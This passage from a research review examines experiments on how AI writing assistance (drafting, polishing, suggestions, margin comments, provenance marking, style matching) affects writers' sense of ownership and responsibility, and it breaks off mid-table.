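They then repeated the experiment with 30 new people and added AI suggestions for expanding the prompt. The suggestions were questions, such as how the relationship between the characters influenced the story. The median prompt length rose to about 150 words with both the delay and the slider, over 100 words more than in the first experiment. Ownership was again higher than with the ordinary button, but not significantly higher than it had been without suggestions.

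Those extra 100 words did not raise ownership, which suggests that longer prompts alone are not enough to create it. Joshi and Vogel suspect that thinking matters more than length. Mental demand correlated with ownership at 0.50 and 0.62 in the two experiments, compared with 0.28 and 0.37 for prompt length. They also consider that ownership may have plateaued, or that the suggestions may have steered what people thought about and so made the stories feel less like their own.

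The suggestions may still have affected ownership. With the delayed button, the median was 59 with suggestions and 41 without, and a comparison of about 30 people per group could easily fail to confirm a difference that large. With the slider, the medians were only two points apart.

The results suggest that feelings of ownership depend more on thinking than on word count, but they don't show what people have to think about. A high rating for mental demand could come from inventing a plot or from coping with an irritating interface. To separate effort from personal content, an experiment could have one group do difficult sums before sending a prompt and another spend the same time deciding how the story should end. Both tasks would be demanding, but only the second would add the writer's own ideas to the story. Effort justification predicts that ownership would rise in both groups, at least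 if the sums are unpleasant enough, while psychological ownership theory predicts a much larger rise in the group that chose the ending.

The AI's questions also resemble Socratic mode, but the result is weak evidence of how that mode would perform. Participants answered the questions only to improve a prompt, and the model still wrote the story.

### Whether effort explains the loss of authenticity

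Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, argue that people don't feel distant from AI-assisted work merely because they put less effort into it. In three studies, 651 people in the United States and the United Kingdom recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then answered the same questions about each. The studies measured authenticity, the feeling of being oneself while creating something.

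In the second study, with 250 people, the average authenticity rating was 6.21 out of 7 for work made alone and 4.97 for work made with AI. Scores on a scale closer to ownership, with items such as "This creation reflects who I am", were also lower with AI, at 4.15 against 5.43. People also thought they had put more effort into the work they made alone, rating their effort 5.39 against 3.86 with AI. Carson and colleagues used these effort ratings to estimate how large the other gaps would be if both works had taken the same effort. The gaps in authenticity and in connection to the work remained, but the gaps in quality and in intrinsic motivation, the wish to create for its own sake, disappeared.

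They also divided the 1.25-point authenticity gap among possible explanations. How much of their love people felt was in the work accounted for 0.51 points, effort for 0.16 (about 13% of the gap) and quality for 0.05. Most of the rest remained unexplained. In the third study, effort accounted for an even smaller share, which could have been zero.

Carson and colleagues overstate their findings when they say they ruled out effort justification. They adjusted for people's own ratings of past effort, which removes only as much of effort's influence as the ratings capture. If people come to love what they have worked on, as Norton and colleagues argue, effort may also account for some of the 0.51 points credited to love. In their third study, Carson and colleagues tried to change how much people loved their unaided work by having them dwell on the parts they had or hadn't felt passionate about.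 Neither love nor authenticity changed significantly, so the studies don't show that love causes authenticity.

The participants had also chosen when to use AI. They may have saved it for work they cared less about, which would have felt less authentic even without AI. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or do-it-yourself project as their unaided work, but only 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work. Carson and colleagues relied on memories because they doubted that people would care enough about a laboratory task. That worry is reasonable for authenticity, but in Joshi and Vogel's work, average ownership ratings ranged from below 2 to above 6 for very short stories about nouns the participants hadn't chosen. Studies with random assignment can evidently find large differences in ownership, and random assignment would have made Carson and colleagues' comparison much easier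 to interpret.

People who said that AI had played a more central role felt only slightly less authentic (a correlation of −0.13), which is hard to explain by effort or by the user's share of the work. Carson and colleagues take this to mean that almost any use of AI reduces authenticity. If so, an assistant that leaves most of the work to the user might restore less of that feeling than its designers hope. But a single rating of how central AI was to a remembered project is a rough measure, and in the prompt experiments the amount people wrote made a large difference.

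### Pointless friction and useful work

Suppose the library volunteer types 15 words asking for a funding request. One assistant makes them hold down a button for 54 seconds. Another spends the same time asking which villagers would come on Saturdays and which argument should go first. Only the answers to these questions change the text. Answering them also gives the volunteer control over the request and some knowledge of what is in it.

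The evidence so far gives little reason to expect the send-button delay alone to raise ownership much. In the 1959 experiment, a mildly embarrassing test did not make the group more appealing, and the delay was mild too, with a median frustration rating of 10 out of 100. If it raised ownership, it may have done so mainly by getting some people to add their own details. A stronger nuisance might raise ownership through effort justification, but users can close an assistant that annoys them. Even if they stayed and grew fonder of the text, they would not know it better, so they would be no better prepared to defend it to the charity.

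Norton and colleagues give an example of work that involves no choice. When American housewives resisted instant cake mixes in the 1950s, manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg. More people then bought the mixes, though they caution that there were probably several reasons. An assistant could require a similar token contribution, such as typing the library's name into a finished request. The IKEA effect suggests that even this might make the volunteer value the request a little more, but nothing in the argument would come from the volunteer.

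People seem willing to put up with effort that involves their own reasoning. *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (Rogers, 2025) describes a study in which 20 people used two AI assistants on a simulated stock-trading platform. RecommendAI suggested investments directly. ExtendAI required users to write down their own reasons first, then added feedback and suggestions to them. Participants found writing the reasons burdensome but valued having made the effort, and ExtendAI fitted better with their own thinking. They also liked RecommendAI because it gave them ideas they would not have had. The study was small and concerned decisions rather than ownership, but it suggests that asking for users' reasoning burdens them even when they can see the point of it.

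The Lego and storage-box results also suggest that extra work may not make the volunteer value a request more if hints or questions leave them stuck with half of it. The same could happen in draft-critique mode if the assistant's comments lead a writer to take apart a finished draft and never put it back together.

### When ownership makes people defend mistakes

An assistant that increases users' sense of ownership may not improve their work. Norton and colleagues had people fold an origami frog or crane and bid for it. The folders bid an average of 23 cents for their own pieces, close to the 27 cents that other people bid for pieces made by experts. Other people bid only 5 cents for the folders' pieces. In a separate group of 14, people expected fellow students to bid about as much for their cranes as they did themselves, so they seemed unaware that they were overvaluing them. A volunteer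 who has worked hard on a funding request may similarly fail to see its faults.

In two experiments reported in *Blind in one eye*, Baer and Brown (2012) found that people who felt that an idea was theirs readily took up suggestions that added to it but avoided suggestions that took something away. Baer points out in Fox Business' *Got a Business Idea?* that both kinds of suggestion can be helpful. This matters for an assistant that criticises drafts because correcting a false claim often means deleting it. The volunteer might gladly add a sentence on what the £4,000 would buy but be reluctant to give up an impressive figure about households without internet, especially if they had built a paragraph around it.

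There is some evidence on the other side. The people in Baer and Brown's experiments did not resist every change, so ownership doesn't make people reject all criticism. Joshi and Vogel cite earlier research linking ownership to a stronger sense of responsibility, and in their own experiments people who felt that a story was theirs also tended to feel responsible for it. This could lead a writer to check more carefully. But nobody in the experiments had to correct a mistake, and a person can feel fully responsible for a claim and still refuse to believe that it is wrong. Rogers reports that people made better investment decisions with ExtendAI, which suggests that people can write down their reasons without becoming committed to them, but the study did not test whether they gave up bad reasons when challenged.

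The effect may also depend on where the mistake came from. A writer who feels little ownership of an assistant's paragraph might delete a false figure without regret, but might also not have read the paragraph closely enough to doubt the figure. Researchers could test this by giving people background notes that contain one false figure and having the assistant insert another into the text. Half the participants would make the main choices about the argument, and the other half would receive a finished version. Everyone would then get the same accurate criticism of both figures. If ownership makes people defensive, those who made the choices should be less likely to delete the figure they took from the notes than the one the assistant added.

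## Experiments on who writes the draft and when the AI joins in

A person writing with an AI can edit its draft, have it polish their own, or use it only for ideas. Experiments comparing these arrangements test fairly directly whether the type of help changes how much people feel they own the text. A few also measure whether people would take responsibility for its content.

### Two earlier studies

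Draxler and colleagues tested their postcard scenario in July 2022 with GPT-3, a language model several generations older than current ones. Thirty people each produced four postcards from New York and posted them on a blog-style website. They wrote one themselves and could change up to 30 words of another that the AI had written. For the third, they chose from three AI-written texts, and for the fourth, they were given a single text with no alternatives.

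Participants then marked on a scale from "me" to "AI" who each text should belong to. They claimed the postcard they had written much more strongly than the other three, which did not differ reliably from one another. Editing gave people a greater sense of control over the content than picking or accepting a text did, but it didn't reliably strengthen their claim to the postcard. With only 30 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The scale also measured who people thought *should* own the text, which is closer to a judgment than to a feeling that something is "mine".

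The website had a blank author field where people could type anything. For each kind of AI-written postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI there. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people don't see themselves as the owners of AI-written text but don't publicly credit the AI either. Seventeen of the 30 thought labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory. One described the AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and several expected readers to think less of a message if they knew an AI had helped write it.

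In December 2022, the team gave 96 more people two AI-written postcards each and told them that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written one of them. Participants were more willing to say that a text belonged to Sasha than to the AI, but the gap between whom they saw as the owner and whom they named as the author was larger for Sasha. People therefore seem to have extended an old habit of not crediting ghostwriters to AI, rather than reacting to machines in a special way.

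In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked about responsibility as well as ownership. They paid 379 people in the United States to write an essay or a story of 200 to 250 words. Some wrote alone. Others wrote their own text and could send passages to ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to polish them and add nothing new. In a third arrangement, ChatGPT wrote the first draft, and the participant could ask for changes, edit the text or add to it.

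Afterwards, people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 their ownership of the text and how willing they would be to take responsibility if critics found various problems in it. The table shows the estimated difference from writing alone.

| Rating | Essay, AI polish | Essay, AI first draft | Story, AI polish | Story, AI first draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | −0.08 | −1.32 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Would answer for deceptive content | −0.18 | −0.53 | −0.39 | −0.45 |
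| Would answer for plagiarism | −0.04 | −0.33 | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Would answer for invading privacy | −0.32 | −0.73 | −0.51 | −0.33 |
| Would answer for bias or discrimination | −0.26 | −0.60 | −0.35 | −0.17 |

Writers' sense of ownership fell sharply when the AI wrote the first draft, for both essays and stories. Essay writers were also less willing to take responsibility for each type of problem except plagiarism, and story writers were less willing to take responsibility for deceptive content. The other differences in the table were not statistically reliable after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

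The story results are nevertheless a hint that people's sense of ownership and their sense of responsibility can change separately. Polishing barely changed how much people felt the story was theirs, but it lowered their willingness to answer for problems by an average of 0.41 points, slightly more than the 0.32 points for an AI first draft.

Li and colleagues also measured how much people valued the help. They let each participant choose between $3 to write alone and a randomly chosen amount, from $1.50 to $4.50, to write with AI. For 183 people the AI only polished, and for the other 196 it wrote the first draft. The researchers estimated the pay for writing with AI at which people would be equally likely to take either offer. People were willing to give up $0.85, or 28% of the $3, for an AI first draft, even though this kind of help left them with the least ownership. They would give up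 only $0.10 for polishing. They would also give up more for a draft of a story ($1.24) than of an essay ($0.45).

This design has a serious weakness for studying ownership, because participants chose their own mode after seeing the offer. Someone who cared little about the essay would be more likely to take the AI draft and also less likely to feel attached to the result. Li and colleagues used regression to adjust for age, gender, race, education, pay, confidence in writing, and familiarity with and use of ChatGPT. They did not measure how much people cared about the task, so they could not adjust for it.

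A better comparison would group people by the payment they were randomly offered instead of the mode they chose. High offers drew more people towards the AI, whatever their attitude to the task, so this comparison would preserve the benefit of randomisation. However, being paid more might itself change how people felt about the work. Li and colleagues used the offers to estimate how much money the help was worth to people, not how it affected their sense of ownership.

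### Help with planning, drafting or revising

In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) assigned 253 participants to write a short essay without AI or with AI support for planning, drafting or revising, so participants did not choose which kind of help they got. In the drafting group, the AI turned each participant's own outline into a full draft. Participants felt less ownership with every kind of help, but the drop was slight with planning support and largest with an AI draft.

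An online summary under the same title, *From Planning to Revision* (2026), reports that ratings of whether the writing felt "truly mine" fell by 1.65 points in the drafting group. People in this group attributed 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas to the AI, compared with 10–24% of the text and 11–16% of the ideas in the planning and revising groups. Markers gave the AI-drafted essays an average score of 7.27 out of 9, compared with 5.69 for essays written without AI.

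The 27% is surprising because the participants had worked out their own outlines, but an outline leaves a lot undecided. Suppose the library volunteer gives the assistant three lines: open on Saturdays, help lonely retired villagers, ask for £4,000. To turn them into 300 words, the assistant has to explain why a library should address loneliness, think of something for the villagers to do there, and say how the money would be split between staff and heating. The volunteer would have had to come up with these ideas while drafting. A writer who hands over the wording therefore also hands over many of the smaller decisions that make up an argument.

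Part of the 27% may also be a mistake, because participants estimated the shares themselves and, according to the summary, found it hard to separate ideas from wording when the AI wrote fluent prose. A point from someone's outline can look unfamiliar once it is well expressed. Independent judges could check this by marking which claims in each finished essay already appeared in the outline.

Even after participants revised an AI draft, most of the text was still the AI's. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, a teaching page that draws on several of these experiments, reports that people changed an AI draft more than other participants changed drafts they had written themselves, but about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived.

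Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) found something similar for style in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, in which 81 people edited AI drafts of texts where personal style mattered to them. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own usual style, as measured by software, but left them closer to the AI's. Many participants still thought the edited text represented how they write.

### Copying, collaborating and returning to unaided work

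Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2026) studied what happens after people stop using AI. They gave 269 professionals a writing task from their own line of work, such as human resources, communications or management. The researchers assigned people to write without AI, collaborate with it, or copy and paste its response (Penn State, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*). Those who collaborated wrote a draft first and then refined it with AI (abstract in beSpacific, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*). Everyone then did a second task without AI.

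After the first task, people who had copied reported nearly 20% less ownership than those who had written without AI. They also reported nearly 10% less self-efficacy (here, confidence that they could do the task without AI) and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who had drafted first and then used AI scored about the same as those who had written without it.

Copying initially raised people's enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%. Both ratings dropped when they then had to write for themselves, and their satisfaction with the second text was 21% lower than among people who had written unaided both times. Collaborating with the AI first protected people from this drop. Yin thinks the easy first task made people reluctant to go back to writing by hand. The second task may also have felt worse by comparison.

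The lower self-efficacy and sense of meaning lasted through the second task, but this was only a matter of minutes, since the whole experiment took 20 to 30. There was less reason to expect the loss of ownership to carry over, because ownership is a feeling about a particular text and everyone wrote the second text themselves.

The instruction to copy is more extreme than ordinary answer-giving mode, in which users can change a sentence or ask for another version. The experiment therefore shows the harm of contributing almost nothing, and an assistant that supplies a full draft for editing might do less. The experiment also can't show that collaboration is harmless. With about 90 people in each group, a small loss of ownership could easily go unnoticed, and Gero and colleagues did find a loss when the AI joined only at the revision stage.

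Li and colleagues found that essay writers enjoyed the process less when the AI wrote the first draft. This seems to conflict with the finding that people enjoyed copying, but the tasks differed. The essay writers had to improve the draft, by giving instructions or by editing, and could earn a bonus if readers rated the article highly. The people who copied had nothing further to do. Supervising a draft may be less enjoyable than either writing or not having to write.

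Lee, Yin and colleagues also surveyed 270 people about how they used AI at work, including for tasks other than writing, and found similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the results came only from an artificial writing task. But these workers chose when to collaborate and when to copy, and they may well have copied when the work already seemed pointless.

Two other experiments support some of these findings. In *Beyond Performance*, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) had 408 people do work tasks with AI or by hand. Using AI lowered people's sense of ownership and their sense that the work was meaningful, though less so among those satisfied with their jobs. *Between the Spark and the System* (2026) compared two AI systems in a creative task with 400 people. Those whose system supported their work felt more ownership and identified more with a creative role than those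 whose system automated it.

### Having ideas before asking for them

Writers can also start using AI too early, before they have a draft. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to find arguments for a health claim, for example that urine makes jellyfish stings worse. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to save at least three ideas of their own before they could use it.

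| Average result | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.40 |
| Credit to oneself (1–7) | 3.37 | 4.27 |
| Credit to the AI (1–7) | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in one's creativity (1–7) | 4.63 | 5.30 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Time spent | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

Confidence fell during the task among people who had the AI from the start, but hardly changed among those who thought before using it. One participant with early access said, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all." The difference in the number of ideas between the two groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.063), and their ideas were about equally varied.

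The ownership score included ratings of responsibility, as in Joshi and Vogel's experiments, so it can't separate ownership from responsibility. Qin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which using the AI later increased autonomy, and autonomy increased ownership. But they measured autonomy by asking whether the person was writing with the AI's help or the AI was writing with the person's help. Someone who feels like the author will almost inevitably answer that they were the one writing, so the link between the two ratings is weak evidence about what causes ownership.

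The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because people who had the AI from the start never had a period of thinking alone. The difference between the groups could come from having ideas first or from having to produce three ideas at all. A third group that saw the AI's suggestions and then had to add three ideas without it would help to separate these explanations.

Sharma and Mehler (2025), in *Whodunit?*, came closer to reversing who writes first. In their experiment with 60 people, either the user began the text and the AI refined it, or the AI wrote a draft for the user to start from. The tasks were a professional email and a story. People felt more ownership when they had started the text, and often rated themselves as more creative and confident too. They were about equally willing to accept the technology either way, so designers would not detect a loss of ownership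 by looking at whether users accept an assistant.

### From ownership to responsibility

Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, tested whether people who write with AI feel less responsible because they feel less ownership. They had 138 people complete a writing task by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt they had less control, had invested less of themselves, knew the text less well and saw less of themselves in it. They also reported less ownership and less responsibility. In their analysis, the drop in ownership accounted for the assistant's whole effect on felt responsibility.

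This result fits the theory of psychological ownership well, but the researchers randomly assigned the assistant, not the feeling of ownership. Something else that the assistant changed, such as how carefully people had read the text, might have lowered both ratings. The analysis therefore doesn't show that a design that makes people prouder of a text would also make them feel more answerable for it. The story writers in Li and colleagues' study are a possible counterexample, since polishing seemed to make them less willing to answer for problems while barely changing their sense of ownership.

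The table brings together the main comparisons. A dash marks an outcome for which there is no separate result.

| Study | What people did | People | Mode | Ownership | Responsibility | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draxler and colleagues, first experiment | Wrote a postcard; edited, picked or accepted an AI's | 30 | Everyone used all four | Lower in all three AI modes | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Wrote alone; had AI polish; started from an AI draft | 379 | Chosen after a priced offer | Much lower with an AI draft, little change with polish | Lower with an AI draft, especially for essays | Fewer language errors with either kind of help |
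| Gero and colleagues | Had no AI, or AI for planning, drafting or revising | 253 | Assigned | Slightly lower with planning, lowest with drafting | – | Highest with an AI draft |
| Lee, Yin and colleagues | Wrote alone; drafted, then refined with AI; copied | 269 | Assigned | Nearly 20% lower with copying, similar with refining | – | – |
| Qin and colleagues | Had AI from the start; found own ideas first | 60 | Assigned | Higher with own ideas first | Part of the ownership score | Less overlap with the AI's ideas when people thought first |
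| Rose and colleagues | Wrote by hand; used an assistant | 138 | Assigned | Lower with the assistant | Lower with the assistant | – |
| Sharma and Mehler | Started the text; received an AI's start | 60 | Assigned | Higher when the user started | – | Users often felt more creative when they started |

These experiments measured responsibility only by asking people how they felt or what they would accept. No participant faced a complaint about a false claim or had to decide whether to correct one.

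### Does order matter apart from the amount of AI text?

People who write first generally end up with less AI text, so most of these experiments change both the order of work and the amount of AI text. Either could explain why people who started on their own felt more ownership. In the comparison between copying and collaborating, the people who wrote first also contributed more of the words. In Qin and colleagues' study, participants who thought first finished with ideas that overlapped less with the AI's.

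The results for the three writing stages suggest that ownership depends more on how much the AI contributes than on whether the human goes first. AI help with planning reduced ownership the least, even though it came before everything else. Ownership was lowest with AI drafting, which came after people had planned the essay themselves but supplied the most text and ideas. According to the summary of the study, people often ignored the AI's planning suggestions, which would explain why getting them early did little to reduce ownership.

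Starting the work doesn't preserve people's sense of ownership if the AI then writes everything. In Joshi and Vogel's prompt experiments, people always went first, but they still felt little ownership when their prompt was short.

Whether the person or the AI writes first may affect the person's sense of authorship, even if the final text contains the same number of AI words. In interviews for *PeerPen* (2026), which studied a writing assistant for online mental health support, a participant who felt they were cleaning up the AI's work said it would have been better if the AI had cleaned up theirs. This could be because someone who receives suggestions on their own draft is still its writer and can accept or reject each one, while someone who corrects an AI's draft has become its editor.

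Whoever writes first is also likely to supply most of the final text, because people tend to leave most of a fluent draft alone, as the surviving five-word sequences show. This may be enough reason for a designer to let the user begin. But it implies that a rule that the user drafts first will fail if the assistant then rewrites the whole draft, or if the user's draft is only three bullet points.

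To separate the effect of order from the effect of how much the assistant writes, an experiment would have to fix the amount. Each participant could write 150 words about who will come to the library, and the assistant could write 150 words about the money, with no editing afterwards. Half the participants would read the assistant's paragraphs before writing their own, and the rest would read them after. If order itself matters, those who wrote first should feel more ownership of the combined text. Judges would also need to check whether reading the assistant's part first had changed the participants' ideas.

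### Better text, less ownership

An assistant that protects ownership may produce a worse result. In the study of writing stages, an AI draft raised the average essay score by 1.58 points out of 9, whereas help with planning raised it by 0.16 and help with revising by 0.10. The AI draft also reduced people's sense of ownership the most. Help with revising reduced it somewhat too, while barely improving the essays.

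The effect extends beyond short essays. *Write the bad first draft yourself* recounts a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to a chat assistant cut the time 453 professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and raised graded quality by 18%. In *Support Or Substitution*, Freise and Moritz (2026) found that two ways of providing ChatGPT for problem-solving tasks each improved performance and reduced users' sense of ownership.

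In Li and colleagues' study, essays that ChatGPT had only polished contained an estimated 2.86 fewer grammar and spelling mistakes than essays people wrote alone, and essays that began with an AI draft contained 2.56 fewer. A writer who mainly wants correct English could therefore get it from polishing, with almost no loss of ownership. Neither kind of help measurably improved how well the essays held together.

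AI drafts also made different people's texts on the same topic more alike. Essay scores can rise despite this drawback, because graders usually judge one text at a time. A charity that reads forty funding requests in an afternoon would notice the similarity sooner, and a fluent request that resembles the others may help the library less than a rougher one about its own villagers.

How much the loss of ownership matters also depends on what the writer has to do next. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) examined personal goals, which are useful only if people act on them. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, participants either wrote goals from their own reflections or retyped goals that an AI had written from those reflections. The AI's goals scored higher on the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable, but people felt less ownership of and commitment to them. Two weeks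 later, 72.8% of the people who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

Ownership, measured when people received or wrote the goals, accounted for 32% of the difference in later action. Like the estimate for responsibility, this one is limited because the researchers assigned who wrote the goals, not how people felt about them. The behaviour is harder to dismiss than a rating, and people acted less on the goals that scored higher for quality.

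The loss of ownership was largest among people with little general confidence in their abilities. In Li and colleagues' study, people who doubted their skill at essays would give up $0.68 for an AI draft, while more confident writers would give up $0.17. The studies used different tasks and measures of confidence, but together the results raise the possibility that AI drafts appeal most to the people who would lose the most ownership.

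A funding request is also partly a statement of goals. If it only has to persuade the charity, the volunteer may be right to want the best possible text. But if the assistant has added a weekly lunch for retired villagers to strengthen the case, and the charity pays for it, the volunteer will have to find someone to run it.

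## Experiments on how suggestions and critiques are presented

Once a user has written some text, an assistant can comment on it, rewrite it or suggest the next sentence. Designers also choose where the help appears, how much appears at once, whether the AI's words stay visible and whose style they imitate. Any of these choices could affect how much users feel the text is theirs, even when they write first.

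### Comments in the margin

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of showing AI feedback in Microsoft Word. In one, the reply appeared in a chat panel. In the other, the assistant attached each comment to the words it was about. Twenty-two university students tried both, in random order. With each version, they had eight minutes to correct the grammar and wording of one essay and eight to improve the structure and argument of another.

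The chat replies averaged 302 words. The margin version averaged 14.5 comments per task, each about 29 words long. When correcting grammar and wording, students pasted 199 words at a time with the chat and 35 with the comments. They changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. One student said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." When improving structure, students again pasted less at a time with the comments, but changed about as much of the essay as they did with the chat.

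After using the comments, students agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision (an average rating of 4.0, against 2.3 with the chat) and that they had been in control of it (4.1 against 3.5). They also agreed more strongly that they were responsible for at least part of the text (4.0 against 3.0). This last difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.069), but it was larger than the difference for control, so it is unclear from this study whether students felt more responsible after using the comments.

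The comments also took more mental effort. Students rated mental demand at 81 with the comments and 52 with the chat, though their frustration was not reliably higher. Lou and colleagues see the extra effort as useful because it made students think about each change. But effort and personal contribution rose together, as in the experiments with longer prompts, so either could explain why students felt more ownership.

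The students were revising other people's essays, which were sample answers from an American college admissions test, so they had no sense of ownership for an assistant to weaken. A volunteer who has written a funding request already feels some ownership of it, which an assistant could weaken. The comments could also suggest new wording, so the study compared short feedback placed where it applied with long replies in a separate panel, rather than critique with rewriting.

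Researchers have hardly tested draft-critique mode in the strict sense. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given one group comments on their drafts and another group rewrites by the same model. The closest evidence concerns how AI wording gets into a text. Joshi and Vogel cite an earlier study in which people felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into their text by hand than when the software inserted them.

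In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that added none of its own words to the text. They randomly assigned 401 people to write either a piece about things they were grateful for or a letter thanking someone, with help from one of two assistants. One asked questions, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's hobby, and the other completed the writer's sentences. When a participant typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", the second assistant offered "thank you for always being there for me."

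People who got questions felt more strongly that the text was their own, while those who got completions found the tool easier to use. Among those who got completions, people who accepted more of them liked the tool better but reported less ownership and control. This last result is only a correlation, since people decided how many completions to accept.

The two assistants also differed in timing. Completions appeared after about one second without typing, and questions after 20 seconds or on request. Some people overlooked the questions, so part of the question group's stronger sense of ownership may have come from getting less help. The completion group also had a button that gave advice, such as to recall a specific memory of the person they were thanking. This is close to draft critique, but the same group also got completions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the advice.

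### Longer suggestions and rougher ones

The length of a suggestion affects both ownership and quality. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) had 131 people write three short argumentative essays: one without AI, one with suggestions of about a sentence and one with suggestions of up to a paragraph. The suggestions came from GPT-3, as in the postcard experiment, and participants pressed Tab to see five to choose from. The researchers watched the sessions live on Zoom to make sure nobody also used ChatGPT.

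| Change from writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction with the text (1–20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Quality, as rated by judges (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |

With sentence suggestions, people felt less ownership and wrote slightly worse essays than when they wrote alone. Dhillon and colleagues think that stopping to judge isolated sentences interrupted people's thinking, whereas a suggested paragraph gave them a structure to work with. Paragraph suggestions helped people who didn't write regularly the most, raising their quality scores by 0.53, but made no reliable difference for professional writers.

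The quality gain from paragraphs may partly reflect practice. In two of the three task orders, the paragraph task came straight after the sentence task, and the reverse never happened. Text quality was higher when people had just used sentence suggestions. Task order matters less for the ownership result, because ownership fell by large amounts in both conditions.

Dhillon and colleagues suggest that people were less satisfied because the help made them feel they had put in less effort. Their data give this little support, since overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People may instead have been less satisfied because the text contained less of what they wanted to say.

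Another way to keep writers involved is to make suggestions that they can't use as they are. In *Ai.llude*, Zhou and Sterman (2024) gave 27 creative writers an editor with two kinds of suggestion. One continued the story fluently, and the other strung together four unrelated fragments, such as a plot event, a detail of the setting and a squirrel running past. Writers kept an average of 60% of the words in the fluent suggestions but 16% in the fragments, and made nearly twice as many edits to the fragments.

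The rough suggestions therefore left more of the wording to the writer. Some writers deleted these suggestions entirely but said they had helped with thinking about where the story should go. Others preferred the fluent suggestions when they were stuck. Zhou and Sterman conclude that the connection between rewriting suggestions and feeling ownership is still unclear. Writers could use both kinds of suggestion in the same story, so a rating of the whole story could not separate their effects, and ownership was only weakly related to how much AI text remained or how much people edited.

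### Marking the AI's words

In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) built an editor that records the AI's contributions to help writers keep track of which sentences are their own. It shows AI-written text in orange and AI-influenced text in green, and a timeline below the prompt box shows when the person wrote and when they used the model. Writers can switch these displays on and off. According to *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024), the editor was meant to strengthen writers' sense of agency, control and ownership, and to help them follow publishers' rules on AI. Writers expected the editor to make them more open with others about their use of AI.

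*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a paper on creative co-writing, reports that a system for tracking where text came from increased writers' sense of agency and ownership because it led them to think about what the AI had contributed. The effect probably depends on how much AI text the record shows. A writer may feel reassured to see only two AI-written sentences on a page, but has good reason to feel less like its author if the AI wrote almost all of it.

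The better test of marking is therefore whether it makes people's sense of ownership more accurate, not whether it increases it. Colour can show fairly well where wording came from, but the source of ideas is harder to show, because a writer may reject a suggestion and later make the same point in their own words. The green category is meant to cover such influence, but software can't observe everything a writer has taken from a suggestion.

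Zhang and colleagues built a sentence-by-sentence editor that marks suggestions only until the writer accepts them. They propose adding a running meter of the AI's share of the draft, or faint permanent marks, but have not tested either.

### Matching the writer's style

Zhang and colleagues used this editor to test two other features: presenting the assistant as a coach and having it imitate the user's style. Each of their 176 participants wrote three professional documents of at least 200 words. They had no AI help with an email proposing a business partnership, ordinary suggestions for a product feature proposal, and suggestions from "Emma", a style and tone coach, for a job application letter.

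Half the participants, chosen at random, also supplied a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o summarised the sample's style in five points, and the editor added these to the instructions for every suggestion.

Ownership was 1.03 points lower on a 7-point scale for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 points lower for the letter. Style matching raised ownership by an average of 0.43 points. As in Joshi and Vogel's experiments, the ownership score included feelings of responsibility. Participants rated both AI-assisted tasks about 0.9 points easier than the email, also on a 7-point scale. Compared with the email, quality was 0.28 points lower for the proposal and not reliably lower for the letter.

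The loss for the proposal was about 17% of the scale's range, compared with about 19% (3.66 points) for sentence suggestions in Dhillon and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the questions and tasks differed, but replacing GPT-3 with a much more capable model does not seem to have solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues paired each document with the same kind of assistance for every participant, so the losses of 1.03 and 0.85 can't be attributed to the AI alone. People may feel less attached to a product proposal for an imaginary company than to an email, whoever helps with it. Comparing the two losses also can't establish whether a coach is better than an ordinary assistant, because a job application is more personal than a proposal. The researchers acknowledge this and say their results describe combinations of document and assistance.

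Although the model was presented as a coach named "Emma", it also never commented on what the person had written. Its instructions were to continue the letter with exactly one sentence of fewer than 20 words, without explanation. The result therefore shows that a coaching label does not prevent a loss of ownership, but it does not show how actual coaching or draft-critique mode affects ownership.

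The effect of style matching is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned it at random within each kind of document. But the average of 0.43 includes the email, which had no suggestions to match. The ownership scores estimated by their statistical model show where the increase came from.

| Document | Help | Ownership without style matching | Ownership with style matching | Difference |
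|---|---|---|---|---|
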